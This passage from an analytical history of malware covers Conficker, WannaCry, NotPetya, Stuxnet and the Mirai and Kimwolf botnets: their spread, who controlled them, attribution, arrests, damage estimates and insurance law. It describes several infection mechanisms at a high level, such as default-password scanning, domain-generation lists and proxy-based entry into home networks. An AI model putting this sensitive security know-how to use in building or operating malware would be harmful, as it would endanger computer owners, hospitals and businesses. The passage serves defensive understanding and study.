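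Checking targets in advance would be much more effective than expelling offenders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has 100 affiliates, each with a 2% chance in a given year of attacking something like a major pipeline. The chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and expulsion can't lower it because expulsion comes only after an attack. A check that stopped nine in ten of these attacks would cut each affiliate's chance to 0.2% and the group's to about 18%. A core group with many affiliates would therefore need to see every target beforehand.

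Core groups can enforce such limits when they care enough. The business club let its members attack banks almost anywhere else but kept Russia off limits for years. That ban protected the club from the police closest to it. Bans on attacking hospitals mainly protect strangers, and groups have enforced them much less reliably. In December 2022 an affiliate of LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware operations, attacked a children's hospital in Toronto. It took LockBit about two weeks to apologise, expel the affiliate and give the hospital a free decryption tool.

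## Conficker: a well-built worm that was hardly used

Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about four weeks earlier. SRI International, an American research institute, monitors a block of internet addresses for break-in attempts. On 20 November it saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to get in, little more than the usual background from older worms. By nine the next morning there were 115,000 an hour. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports these figures.

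Conficker infected millions of computers. Its makers improved it for more than four months and then used it for less than four weeks, to sell fake antivirus software and send spam.

Conficker could spread without any action by a computer's owner, like the worms that the Windows firewall had nearly wiped out after 2004. Either a firewall or the patch would have kept out the original version. But one security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009, and many people with pirated copies avoided updates. Later versions also spread on USB sticks and by guessing passwords such as "123456". The worm reached the British, French and German armed forces and, according to LAist's *Conficker worm vs. the Cabal*, Houston's municipal court.

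### How the makers kept control

Every day, each copy of Conficker's original version calculated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried them every three hours, looking for an update. GameOver Zeus later used a similar list as a fallback, and in both cases defenders had to block every address.

Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could register addresses before the makers did and count the bots that called in. They could not give the bots orders, because Conficker, like GameOver Zeus, accepted only updates signed with its makers' secret key. In late December the makers adopted a method for protecting their updates that its designers had published only in October.

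The worm used little of a computer's capacity or bandwidth, so owners rarely noticed it. The original version checked whether the computer had a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some researchers to suspect that the makers lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law.

| Version | Appeared | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | Original version, with 250 addresses a day under five endings such as .com |
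| B | 29 December 2008 | Spread by USB stick and weak passwords, disabled antivirus programs, used eight endings |
| B++ | Mid-February 2009 | Could receive updates without visiting one of the listed addresses |
| C | Around the start of March 2009 | 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings, and updates passed directly between bots |
| E | 7 April 2009 | Installed fake antivirus software and a spam program on computers with version C, then removed itself on 3 May |

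Several of these changes were responses to what defenders had done. Version A, for example, relied on a file from an outside website to tell which country a computer was in. When the site's owners moved the file, the worm spread less well, so version B carried its own copy.

### The Conficker Working Group

Researchers began by registering the addresses one at a time, often at their own expense. The security company FireEye had recently tried this against Srizbi, a spam botnet, but ran short of money after about two weeks, and the operators regained control. To avoid the same problem, the researchers fighting Conficker asked ICANN, which coordinates internet names, to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed to the request, the first of its kind it had received.

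In early February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, antivirus companies, academics and the companies that run top-level domains such as .com formed the Conficker Working Group. They registered the domains the worm was due to contact and pointed them at their own servers. Microsoft also offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's makers. Version B++ appeared four days after the group went public, and version C soon afterwards.

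Version C was due to start using its longer list on 1 April, so the group had less than three weeks to persuade the organisations that run more than 100 national domain endings to help. Most agreed, though a few said their countries' laws prevented it. The group also had to check for addresses that already belonged to someone. Southwest Airlines owned one that the bots were due to visit on 13 March, and millions of them might have overloaded its website if the airline had not redirected the traffic.

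Version C raised the number of addresses to block each day from 250 to 50,000, but missing one mattered less. Each bot running version C tried only 500 of the 50,000, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular one. If the worm's makers got hold of *m* addresses, the chance that a bot would reach at least one of them that day was about 1 − 0.99^*m*. They would have needed 69 addresses to reach half the bots, whereas under version A or B a single missed address could in principle reach every bot that called in. Some members of the group thought the long list was a decoy to wear them out, and that the real threat was the bots' ability to update one another.

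They were partly right. On 1 April, after weeks of alarming press coverage, the group blocked every address and nothing happened. A week later the makers sent version E from bot to bot, which blocking addresses could not prevent.

The group had also made mistakes in March, when it failed to register either two or three addresses (The Rendon Group gives both numbers). Nearly a million computers moved to version C that month, some of them before those mistakes. After that, the makers never regained control of the millions still running versions A and B. Almost everyone interviewed considered this a success, but they called the attempt to clean infected computers an "absolute failure". Nobody had identified the makers.

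This is largely the defenders' judgment of their own work, since The Rendon Group interviewed 15 of them and let them review the draft. But some of them said that a determined worm author would eventually have found a gap, so part of the defenders' success may have depended on how little their opponents tried.

### How many computers it infected

SRI estimated that 1 to 1.5 million computers were infected by late December 2008. F-Secure later estimated as many as 15 million, which other researchers thought too high. A year after the worm's release, the group's data suggested that between 5 and 13 million computers had version A or B. Version C fell from more than a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 by December.

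*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked Conficker until September 2014 using the Working Group's server records. The servers logged 223 million different IP addresses in 2009 alone, but counting addresses had exaggerated Storm's size, so the study counted the addresses seen in an average hour. This method misses computers that are switched off but shows fairly well how quickly the number of infected computers rises or falls.

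For each of 62 countries, they fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a constant proportion. After the peak, the number of bots in week *t* is

*H* · e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ))

where *H* is the number at the peak, *t*ₚ is the week of the peak and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median value of γ was 0.009, which means a fall of 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, a year. Half the infections would disappear in about 77 weeks.

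Conficker kept spreading on its own after its makers released their last version, and infections peaked some 20 months later, around the end of 2010.

Conficker still infected nearly a million computers in 2014. Asghari told CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining ones "might remain infected forever". *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives the latest available figure, up to 500,000. A steady fall of 37% a year from one million would have left about 110,000 by then. Either the remaining computers were unusually unlikely to be cleaned or replaced, or the two totals were counted differently.

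### What the makers did with it

Even the original version had a link to scareware, software that uses false warnings to frighten people into paying for useless protection. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the worm made infected computers try to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz, which paid hackers to distribute scareware. In 12 hours on 24 November, the site received more than 83 million requests from at least 179,000 addresses. The file wasn't there, so the worm's makers may have botched an attempt to earn commission or wanted to flood a rival's site.

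Version E of Conficker installed a fake antivirus program called Spyware Protect 2009 and a copy of Waledac, a separate worm that sent spam and could steal data. The Rendon Group thought Conficker's makers might have rented out the botnet, because other people had written Waledac and version E deleted itself after a few weeks. The group knew of no further instructions from the makers.

The Working Group's blocking can explain why the makers did so little with versions A and B, but not why they stopped using version C, which they could still update directly. Storm's pharmacy spam probably took in about $7,000 a day with fewer than 40,000 bots, so even a few hundred thousand computers could have supported a good business.

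One explanation is that Conficker had attracted too much attention. In a 2019 *New York Times* article summarised by Bekker, the journalist Mark Bowden wrote that most experts now believed Ukrainian criminals had built Conficker for theft and found it "too hot to use", though some disagreed. Bowden, who had written a book about the worm, relied on a December 2015 article in a journal for people with security clearances. Operators who live off a botnet usually do better by keeping it quiet, and a worm that spreads by itself is hard to keep small.

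The timing only partly supports this explanation. The makers released version E a week after 1 April, when publicity was at its height. People frightened of attention might have waited, although they might also have wanted some quick money before giving up.

Fear of attention is the most plausible reason Conficker's makers left version C unused, but nobody outside the group can confirm it. Another theory is that the worm was a test of the defenders, or a distraction from malware such as Zeus that was making criminals rich. A test would explain the careful revisions, but it would hardly need fake antivirus software. There is little public evidence that a government built Conficker as a weapon. Arrests cannot explain the makers' silence, because they came in 2011, two years after the last version.

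### Who could decide to do harm

Conficker's makers could have done far more damage. Phillip Porras of SRI warned in March 2009 that in the worst case an attacker could use the worm to disrupt "the Internet itself". Its design would have let the makers send out a program that wiped every computer they could reach, and NotPetya showed in 2017 how much damage a destructive worm could do.

The signature limited who could make that choice. Anyone who found a computer infected with Mydoom could use its back door, so the least careful person to find it could decide what happened to it. Only Conficker's makers, or customers they chose to serve, could send orders to its botnet, which reduces *n* in the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* to one or a few. Some experts thought a skilled group or a government could have broken the protection and taken over the botnet, but there is no sign that anyone did.

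Keeping control of the worm was in its makers' own interest and isn't evidence that they cared about anyone else. They had released a program that spread into military networks and turned off antivirus software. Whatever the reason, their restraint spared other people a great deal of harm, but they could have changed their minds at any time.

### What the 2011 arrests established

In June 2011 police took action against scareware sellers in the United States and several other countries. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had questioned 16 people and carried out 19 raids. According to IT World Canada, the SBU alleged that those questioned had used Conficker to spread fake antivirus software.

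American officials were more guarded. The FBI did not mention Conficker in its press materials, and when KrebsOnSecurity asked, a spokeswoman said only that there were "indications" that a variant of the worm had been one way of delivering the scareware. Dark Reading's *Two Fake AV Rings Busted By FBI In Operation Trident Tribunal* reported that the FBI had not confirmed that its case and the Ukrainian one were the same. The SBU's photograph of the seized computers was identical to one it had published after the Zeus arrests the previous autumn, and KrebsOnSecurity could not tell whether this was a mistake or a deception.

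The Department of Justice (2011) announced charges against two Latvians that week, but CRN's *FBI Busts International Scareware Rings* connects them with a separate scheme worth about $2 million. LAist reported that the people arrested in Ukraine had been leasing part of the botnet. If so, they were customers, and the arrests did not reveal who wrote the worm. The arrests did provide some evidence that a scareware gang had used it.

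### The cost of cleaning up

Conficker harmed people even when its makers did nothing with it. One employee's USB stick could reinfect a company's fully cleaned network. The Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker* describes organisations whose cleaned computers caught the worm again after a restart. Members of the Working Group gave up nights and weekends and occasionally shut down a legitimate website by mistake. Other criminals sold fake Conficker removal kits.

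Infected computers may also have been easier targets for other criminals. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the IP addresses with GameOver Zeus during six weeks in late 2014 also appeared in the Conficker records. Computers' IP addresses change, which can distort that figure, and comparing the two lists day by day gave 6%. Conficker may have made computers more vulnerable by disabling their defences, or both infections may have reached computers whose owners neglected them. Countries with national programmes to help people clean their computers reduced Conficker infections no faster than others.

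The sum most often linked to Conficker, about $72 million, measures losses from a scareware scheme. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Sergey Kamratov, et al* lists 960,000 victims and $71 million in losses. The scheme began around 2006, two years before the worm existed, and the summary does not mention Conficker. Press accounts also disagree about who lost the money. IT World Canada described it as a cost to the banking industry, and The American Scholar described it as money taken from bank accounts. Prosecutors described people paying for fake software.

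Asghari and colleagues attribute nearly a million sales to Conficker's fake antivirus program, and Heckel repeats the claim. That figure is very unlikely, because version E went only to computers with version C, which accounted for about a million addresses at the time. Almost every owner would have had to pay within four weeks. If 1.3% had paid, the share Fox-IT estimated for CryptoLocker, there would have been about 13,000 sales, worth $650,000 to $1.3 million at $50 to $100 each.

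None of these sums includes the cost of cleaning up, which is harder to estimate. Estimates of the number of infected computers range from five to 13 million, so even with an agreed cost per computer, the highest total would be more than two and a half times the lowest. Some companies paid to clean the same computers several times, and many owners never cleaned theirs.

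## WannaCry and NotPetya: destructive worms from state units

Two worms in 2017 locked or wiped the computers they reached, whereas Conficker's makers could have wiped millions but never did. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which appeared in May, and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, which appeared in June. If those governments were right, professionals wrote both worms on state orders.

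### A leaked tool and an existing patch

Both worms exploited a flaw in the Windows software for sharing files over a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found the flaw and written a program, EternalBlue, that could use it to take over another machine without a password or any action by the owner. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, apparently after a warning from the agency. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online, along with other NSA tools.

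The risk from EternalBlue depended on how carefully one agency used it until a leak made the exploit available to anyone who could download a file. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The leak raised *n* from one or a few to many thousands.

Symantec found that WannaCry's makers had used earlier versions in a few small attacks between February and April, spreading them with stolen passwords. Within four weeks of the EternalBlue leak, they had added the exploit, which let the same ransomware spread around the world in a day.

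### WannaCry in the British health service

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. It also searched for other vulnerable machines on the same network and at random internet addresses, and it reached the National Health Service (NHS) by chance.

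WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 did not report infections, but some shut down email and other systems because they had received no central advice in time, and others lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Staff used pen and paper and sent messages over WhatsApp. Five trusts diverted emergency patients elsewhere, and at least 139 people had an urgent cancer referral cancelled. The worm also infected 595 GP practices. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

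Malware had disrupted hospitals before this attack, although the Carnegie Endowment (2018) called it the first time that malware had put lives at risk. Christopher Maxwell's adware botnet had disrupted one in Seattle more than ten years earlier, and a ransomware attack in October 2016 had led a trust in northern Lincolnshire to cancel 2,800 appointments.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available, though many people blamed the roughly 5% of NHS equipment that still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer updated. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, which ran the service's national IT systems, had asked trusts to install the patch. It could not make them do so, and nobody checked whether they had. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry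 out of even the unpatched machines.

That evening, Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, accidentally stopped most new copies of the worm from locking files. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address and shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it for about $11 to count infections, as Conficker's defenders had done. He learned only later that this had stopped the encryption. The National Audit Office reports that 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, probably because the worm had reached them before he acted.

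Hutchins thought WannaCry's makers had included the check to detect analysts' test machines, which often simulate a response from any address a program contacts. If so, their precaution against analysis let anyone switch the worm off by registering the address for $11. Conficker's makers, by contrast, had used a cryptographic key to keep others from controlling their worm.

### What WannaCry earned

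WannaCry's ransom notes directed victims to pay into one of three bitcoin addresses. The addresses held about $140,000 when someone emptied them in early August 2017, an amount that Storm's pharmacy spam probably took in every 20 days. At $300 each, that was fewer than 470 payments, covering about 0.2% of the infected computers. Fox-IT estimated that 1.3% of CryptoLocker's victims paid. With so few addresses, WannaCry's makers could not easily tell which victims had paid, and word soon spread that paying was unlikely to recover the files. The NHS told its trusts not to pay and reported that none did.

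In December 2017 the United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry. The following September, American prosecutors announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. They linked the attack to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, partly through code and online accounts that the attackers had used in both. North Korea denied involvement, and no court has tested the evidence.

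The group behind WannaCry was capable of robbing a central bank, so its poorly designed system for collecting $300 ransoms is odd. Some researchers suspected that the group had released the worm before it was ready, perhaps by mistake. That would explain both the payment system and the easily found kill switch, but nobody outside the group has confirmed it.

### NotPetya and the accounting software

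NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, a program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax information to the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, accessed the program's code and hid their own in its updates. The first altered update went out on 14 April, the day the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, so the operation was under way before the leak. The officers altered two more, on 15 May and 21 June.

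On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, the attackers redirected computers looking for M.E.Doc updates to a server they controlled in France. From 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time, that server delivered NotPetya. The worm looked for other computers on the same network and used stolen passwords to log in to them. If that failed, it tried EternalBlue or a related tool, EternalRomance. The password theft put even patched machines at risk, according to the trade site Smarter MSP.

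NotPetya then encrypted files, restarted the computer and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. The note imitated existing ransomware called Petya, but NotPetya's makers could not restore the files, so paying was useless.

NotPetya reached Heritage Valley in Pennsylvania, a group of two hospitals and 78 smaller sites, at 7:23 a.m. local time, two hours and nine minutes after the server began delivering the worm. It came through a connection to another infected organisation's network. Staff lost their cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and some administrative systems for almost a month.

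The White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, as did Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The White House statement, reproduced by The Cipher Brief, called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". In October 2020 a grand jury charged six GRU officers from Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) states that the charges are only accusations. They are unusually specific, with dates and a role for each officer, but prosecutors have not had to present their evidence in court.

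### Whether the spread was recklessness or an accepted cost

NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but reached more than 60 countries, including Russia, according to The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*. The officers behind it may not have thought hard about where it would spread, or they may have known that it would hit foreign companies and decided that the attack was worth it.

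NotPetya's makers probably did not want to damage Russia, so the damage there suggests that they misjudged how far it would spread. NotPetya searched for victims only on networks connected to the infected computer, whereas WannaCry tried random addresses across the internet. The makers may have expected the narrower search to keep most of the damage in Ukraine and underestimated how many company networks cross borders.

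Haste may have played a part too. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that hackers must trade off an operation's speed, power and control against one another. He compares five operations against Ukraine that governments and researchers have attributed to Russian-sponsored hackers. NotPetya took six months to prepare, compared with 31 months for a 2016 attack on the power grid, and affected far more computers than any of the others. But the hackers had poor control over it, and Maschmeyer lists "collateral damage and unintended consequences" among its results.

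However, the GRU officers could find out who was at risk. The altered updates collected the official identification number of every company using M.E.Doc, and the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the officers looked up some of these numbers to identify the organisations behind them. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has such a number, so those collected would have included the numbers of multinationals' local branches. The officers had more than ten weeks between the first altered update and the attack, and they could have used the numbers to spare foreign companies.

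Hackers working for Russia also seem to have known how to limit a worm's spread. Bad Rabbit, another of Maschmeyer's five cases, was released in October 2017 after about a year's preparation, so work on it had probably begun before NotPetya's release. Maschmeyer credits Bad Rabbit with "controlled proliferation" but rates its strategic effect as negligible. Of the five, he found a measurable strategic effect only in NotPetya, which he described to the journalist Julia Angwin as the exception among Russian operations that had mostly failed to weaken Ukraine. A military unit might therefore regard NotPetya as a success despite the loss of control. Damage to foreign firms may even have helped by making Ukraine look like a risky place to do business.

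Prosecutors also allege that the officers celebrated the attack. This is weak evidence about the foreign victims, because the officers may have celebrated before anyone knew how far the worm had spread.

If the indictment is accurate, the officers probably knew that foreign companies with Ukrainian branches would suffer, and went ahead. They are much less likely to have foreseen the damage to Heritage Valley, which the worm reached through someone else's network. They were still reckless to release a program that spread between networks without checking where those networks led.

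### Which kinds of care the two units showed

The GRU officers tried to avoid being caught by using false names, renting servers through resellers, paying in cryptocurrency and programming NotPetya to delete logs. The ransom note also made a military attack look like a crime. Vice's *NotPetya Ushered In a New Era of Malware* argues that the worm's makers seemed to have designed it to turn attention away from themselves, and that the stolen NSA code led people to blame the agency. But the NSA's EternalBlue exploit was also very effective for breaking into other computers, so its presence doesn't show that anyone meant it as a distraction.

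The disguise lasted about eight months, until Western governments named Russia. Being identified did the officers little harm, because Russia does not extradite its citizens. A state unit hides mainly so that its government can deny involvement, whereas Ancheta had to hide to stay out of prison.

Neither worm did much to keep infected machines working. WannaCry's makers had a reason to let paying victims recover their files, but their payment system made this difficult. NotPetya's makers wanted the machines to fail. Under the earlier calculation of a bot's value, *r*/*h*, an attacker who gets everything he wants from a computer on the day he destroys it has no reason for restraint.

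They showed even less care for third parties. WannaCry attacked whatever it found, and nothing in the indictment suggests that NotPetya's makers tried to exempt hospitals. Ransomware groups such as DarkSide have had to worry that attacking the wrong victim would provoke police action against their business. A military unit has no business to lose, though its government may face sanctions.

### Stuxnet's limits

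A state can build a more careful worm. A Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet in June 2010, and news reports have attributed it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has acknowledged it. Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, and it did damage only where it found industrial controllers set up like the plant's. An infected USB stick could pass it to no more than three computers, and the version researchers found was due to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. Even so, it reached about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The limits on its damage worked much better than the limits on its spread, so most of the other owners had little to do except remove it. Maschmeyer estimates that Stuxnet took five years to develop, ten times as long as NotPetya.

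### Why damage estimates are unreliable

The usual figure for NotPetya's cost is $10 billion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative repeats it but doubts that the attack was necessarily the most destructive in history. The figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed in 2018. The government has not published its calculation, so outsiders cannot check it, but the losses reported by individual victims are easier to examine.

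| Organisation | Loss | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage Valley | Over $2 million | Cost of response and recovery, from the indictment |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | About $400 million | Cost of response and recovery, from the indictment |
| Maersk, a shipping company | $300 million | Carnegie Endowment's figure for 2017 |
| Mondelez, a food company | Over $100 million | Claim against its insurer |
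| Merck, a drug company | $300 million | Carnegie Endowment's figure for 2017 |
| Merck, if it is the unnamed drug company in the indictment | Over $500 million | Cost of response and recovery |
| Merck | About $1.4 billion | Claim against its insurers |

The largest estimate of Merck's losses is nearly five times the smallest. The figures may measure different things, since a company can count lost sales as well as repairs, and some of those sales are only delayed. A company suing its insurer also has reason to count everything, while one reporting to shareholders may want to reassure them. Prosecutors and governments have reason to stress the harm.

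The five organisations in the table lost between about $1.1 billion and $2.2 billion, depending on which figure is used for Merck. The remaining $8 billion or so of the White House estimate must come from other organisations, including those in Ukraine. Many of these did not publish their losses, so any estimate of the total involves a good deal of guesswork. The public figures also leave out damage to Russia, which the Irregular Warfare Initiative says nobody has tried to measure. NotPetya almost certainly cost well over $1 billion, and probably several billion.

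WannaCry's cost is no clearer. Within days, Cyence, a company that models cyber risks, put it at $4 billion, while others expected hundreds of millions. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of 19,494 by assuming the usual number of follow-up appointments for each first one. It did not plan to find out the true number, and nobody counted cancelled GP appointments. The NHS had not calculated the cost of the attack when the National Audit Office reported on it. The health department later estimated £92 million, most of it for IT work after the week of the attack.

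The number of infected computers is a poor measure of a worm's damage. NotPetya reached fewer countries than WannaCry but probably did more damage, because it could use stolen passwords to spread through a company's whole network and it left files unrecoverable.

### Law and insurance

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish between military and civilian targets. As an indiscriminate attack, the International Committee of the Red Cross gives the example of releasing into an open network a self-spreading program that exploits a flaw in both civilian and military systems. WannaCry fits that description closely, and NotPetya fits most of it. But Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano argue in *Limiting Viral Spread* that automated operations of this kind have so far fallen below the threshold of a use of force, so those laws do not formally regulate them. This is open to dispute in NotPetya's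 case, since Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in eastern Ukraine. However, Maschmeyer found that Russia's cyber operations played no part in that fighting.

The most concrete legal consequences have been for insurance. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its NotPetya losses, relying on a clause in its property policies that excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action". Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck, and in May 2023 an appeals court held that the clause did not cover an attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian customers. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Mondelez had settled a similar case against Zurich in 2022. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from serious state-backed attacks. Coverage for a future attack like NotPetya may therefore depend on whether a government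 wrote the worm.

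## Mirai and Kimwolf: young operators and hijacked household devices

Eight months before WannaCry, a botnet of security cameras, video recorders and home routers began knocking well-defended websites offline. Three Americans aged about 20 had built the botnet, called Mirai, to make money. One of them soon released its code publicly, and criminals were still building on it in 2026.

### How Mirai took over cameras and routers

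Many household devices left the factory with a standard username and password, which their owners rarely changed. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, describe how the program used this:

1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted remote logins.
2. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. The passwords included "admin" and "123456".
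3. If a pair worked, it sent the address and the login to a report server.
4. A separate program then logged in and installed Mirai.
5. The new bot killed any rival malware, closed the entrance it had come through, and began scanning for more devices while it waited for orders.

Restarting a device removed Mirai. The password stayed the same, though, so another bot could infect the device again.

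The researchers monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's scans, which they recognised by a quirk in how the program numbered its messages. Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016 and infected 64,500 devices in 20 hours. The number of infections at first doubled about every 76 minutes, compared with every nine minutes for Blaster in 2003. In September between 200,000 and 300,000 devices were scanning at any one time. The scans came from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, so counting addresses would have exaggerated the botnet's size even more than it did for Storm.

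Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of Mirai infections. Criminals considered machines in these regions low-quality and useful mainly for relaying traffic and for denial-of-service attacks, so Mirai's makers had few other ways to earn money from them.

### The makers and their business

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. They had built Mirai to attack Minecraft servers and sell protection against such attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026). The extortionists who attacked bookmakers in 2001 used a similar scheme, approaching their victims afterward as a "security consultancy".

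On 21 September 2016 Mirai flooded the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers computer crime, with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, 35 times the average size of the 269 attacks on his site since 2012. The site was down for nearly four days.

After Mirai, Jha and Norman turned mainly to click fraud, a less conspicuous crime in which a program imitates a person clicking on an advertisement. Between December 2016 and February 2017 they infected more than 100,000 devices, this time mostly in the United States. American devices probably suited click fraud better, since advertisers pay to reach customers they can sell to.

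Jha had also attacked Rutgers University's network for almost two years, at times shutting down its assignment portal for days. He may have done this as student mischief, or to advertise the protection he sold against such attacks.

In September 2018 an Alaska court sentenced each of the three to five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution, citing their "extraordinary cooperation" with the government (KrebsOnSecurity (2018)). They also gave up a significant amount of cryptocurrency, according to Fox Business' *3 hackers get light sentences after working with the FBI*. Ancheta had gone to prison for 57 months after infecting a similar number of machines.

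### The attack on Dyn

The three men were probably not behind the best-known Mirai attack, although Packet Storm's *Mirai botnet attackers plead guilty for roles in cyberattacks* blamed them for it. On 21 October 2016, floods of traffic disrupted the servers of Dyn, a company that helped run the internet's name service, which turns a site's name into the numerical address a browser needs. Many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter.

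Jha had posted Mirai's source code on a criminal forum three weeks earlier, so by then anyone could have launched the attack. Antonakakis and colleagues sorted Mirai's command servers into 33 groups that shared no infrastructure. The servers used to attack Dyn were in a different group from those of the original botnet, which had attacked Krebs's site. The researchers could not prove that each group had a separate operator, but the separate infrastructure is much better evidence than the coincidence of the name.

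Dyn may not have been the main target. Some of the attack commands targeted Dyn and Sony's PlayStation servers together, and the Dyn addresses under attack handled PlayStation's domain names. Between these attacks, the same botnet attacked Xbox Live and other gaming services. In 2020, American prosecutors announced that someone who was under 18 at the time of the attacks had pleaded guilty to taking part, and they too described an attempt to take the PlayStation network offline. Millions of people probably lost access to other websites because of a quarrel or prank among gamers.

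### What the release of the code changed

Nine days after the attack on Krebs's site, Jha posted the code, giving strangers the means to harm other people. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the makers wanted to fill the internet with copies to hide their own identities as the police closed in.

Writing Mirai took some skill, because the program had to scan quickly on weak hardware, run on many makes of device and report to a server that could handle hundreds of thousands of bots. Someone who downloaded the code needed far less skill. The operator of the botnet that attacked Dyn showed no sign of having improved the program. Yet at one large American internet provider, Antonakakis and colleagues counted up to 61,440 lookups a day for the names of that botnet's command servers, slightly more than the 58,335 for the original botnet. These counts come from one provider, so they are only a rough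 guide to size. Another operator kept adding passwords but ended up 19th of the 33.

The makers' precautions were also easy to remove, because anyone with the published code could edit it. The original program skipped about 340 million addresses, including those of the US Department of Defense. One group of operators, whose botnet attacked the Liberian phone company Lonestar Cell more than 600 times, took the Defense Department off the list of addresses to skip. Conficker's makers, by contrast, had kept a secret key, so nobody else could give their worm orders.

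Posting the code raised *n* in the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of people who could release such a program. The harm didn't rise in proportion, because the operators were competing for the same cameras and routers. Each copy of Mirai removed the others from the devices it reached, and operators also attacked one another's command servers. The number of infected devices rose sharply only in late November, to about 600,000, after one variant began to exploit a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers. That variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which repaired its routers quickly. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained.

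More operators meant a wider range of victims. The researchers imitated a bot and recorded the orders it received, logging 15,194 attacks in five months, nearly all after the release. The 5,046 targets included Minecraft servers, a Russian cooking blog, an Italian politician's website and two Chinese dissident sites. A single group selling protection to game servers is unlikely to have chosen all of these.

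The published code also helped defenders, since Antonakakis and colleagues based their methods for tracking Mirai on it. But they could only monitor the copies, and the code was still in use ten years later. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August 2026 that a new botnet, Evooo1Bot, had taken its attack software from Mirai. Evooo1Bot's developers added ways to exploit flaws dating from 2007 to 2025 and a module that relays an attacker's traffic through the hijacked device.

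### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru, a Mirai variant, appeared in August 2024 and was launching record-sized attacks by mid-2025. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the same operators then wrote separate software for Android TV boxes, and researchers called it Kimwolf.

Mirai could reach only devices that were open to the internet, and most home routers block unrequested connections from outside. Kimwolf got past these routers through residential proxy services, which rent out household internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. The software that adds a device to such a service often comes hidden in mobile apps and games (KrebsOnSecurity (2026)). Kimwolf's operators used these services to send requests into home networks, where they found TV boxes with a developers' tool called Android Debug Bridge open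 without a password.

Synthient, a security start-up, estimated in *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* that Kimwolf had infected at least two million devices. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), about two-thirds were Android TV boxes with no built-in security, mostly cheap, off-brand models. SecurityWeek reported that Synthient saw about 12 million internet addresses a week, roughly six per device. American prosecutors put the number of infected devices at over a million. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives between one and four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf together.

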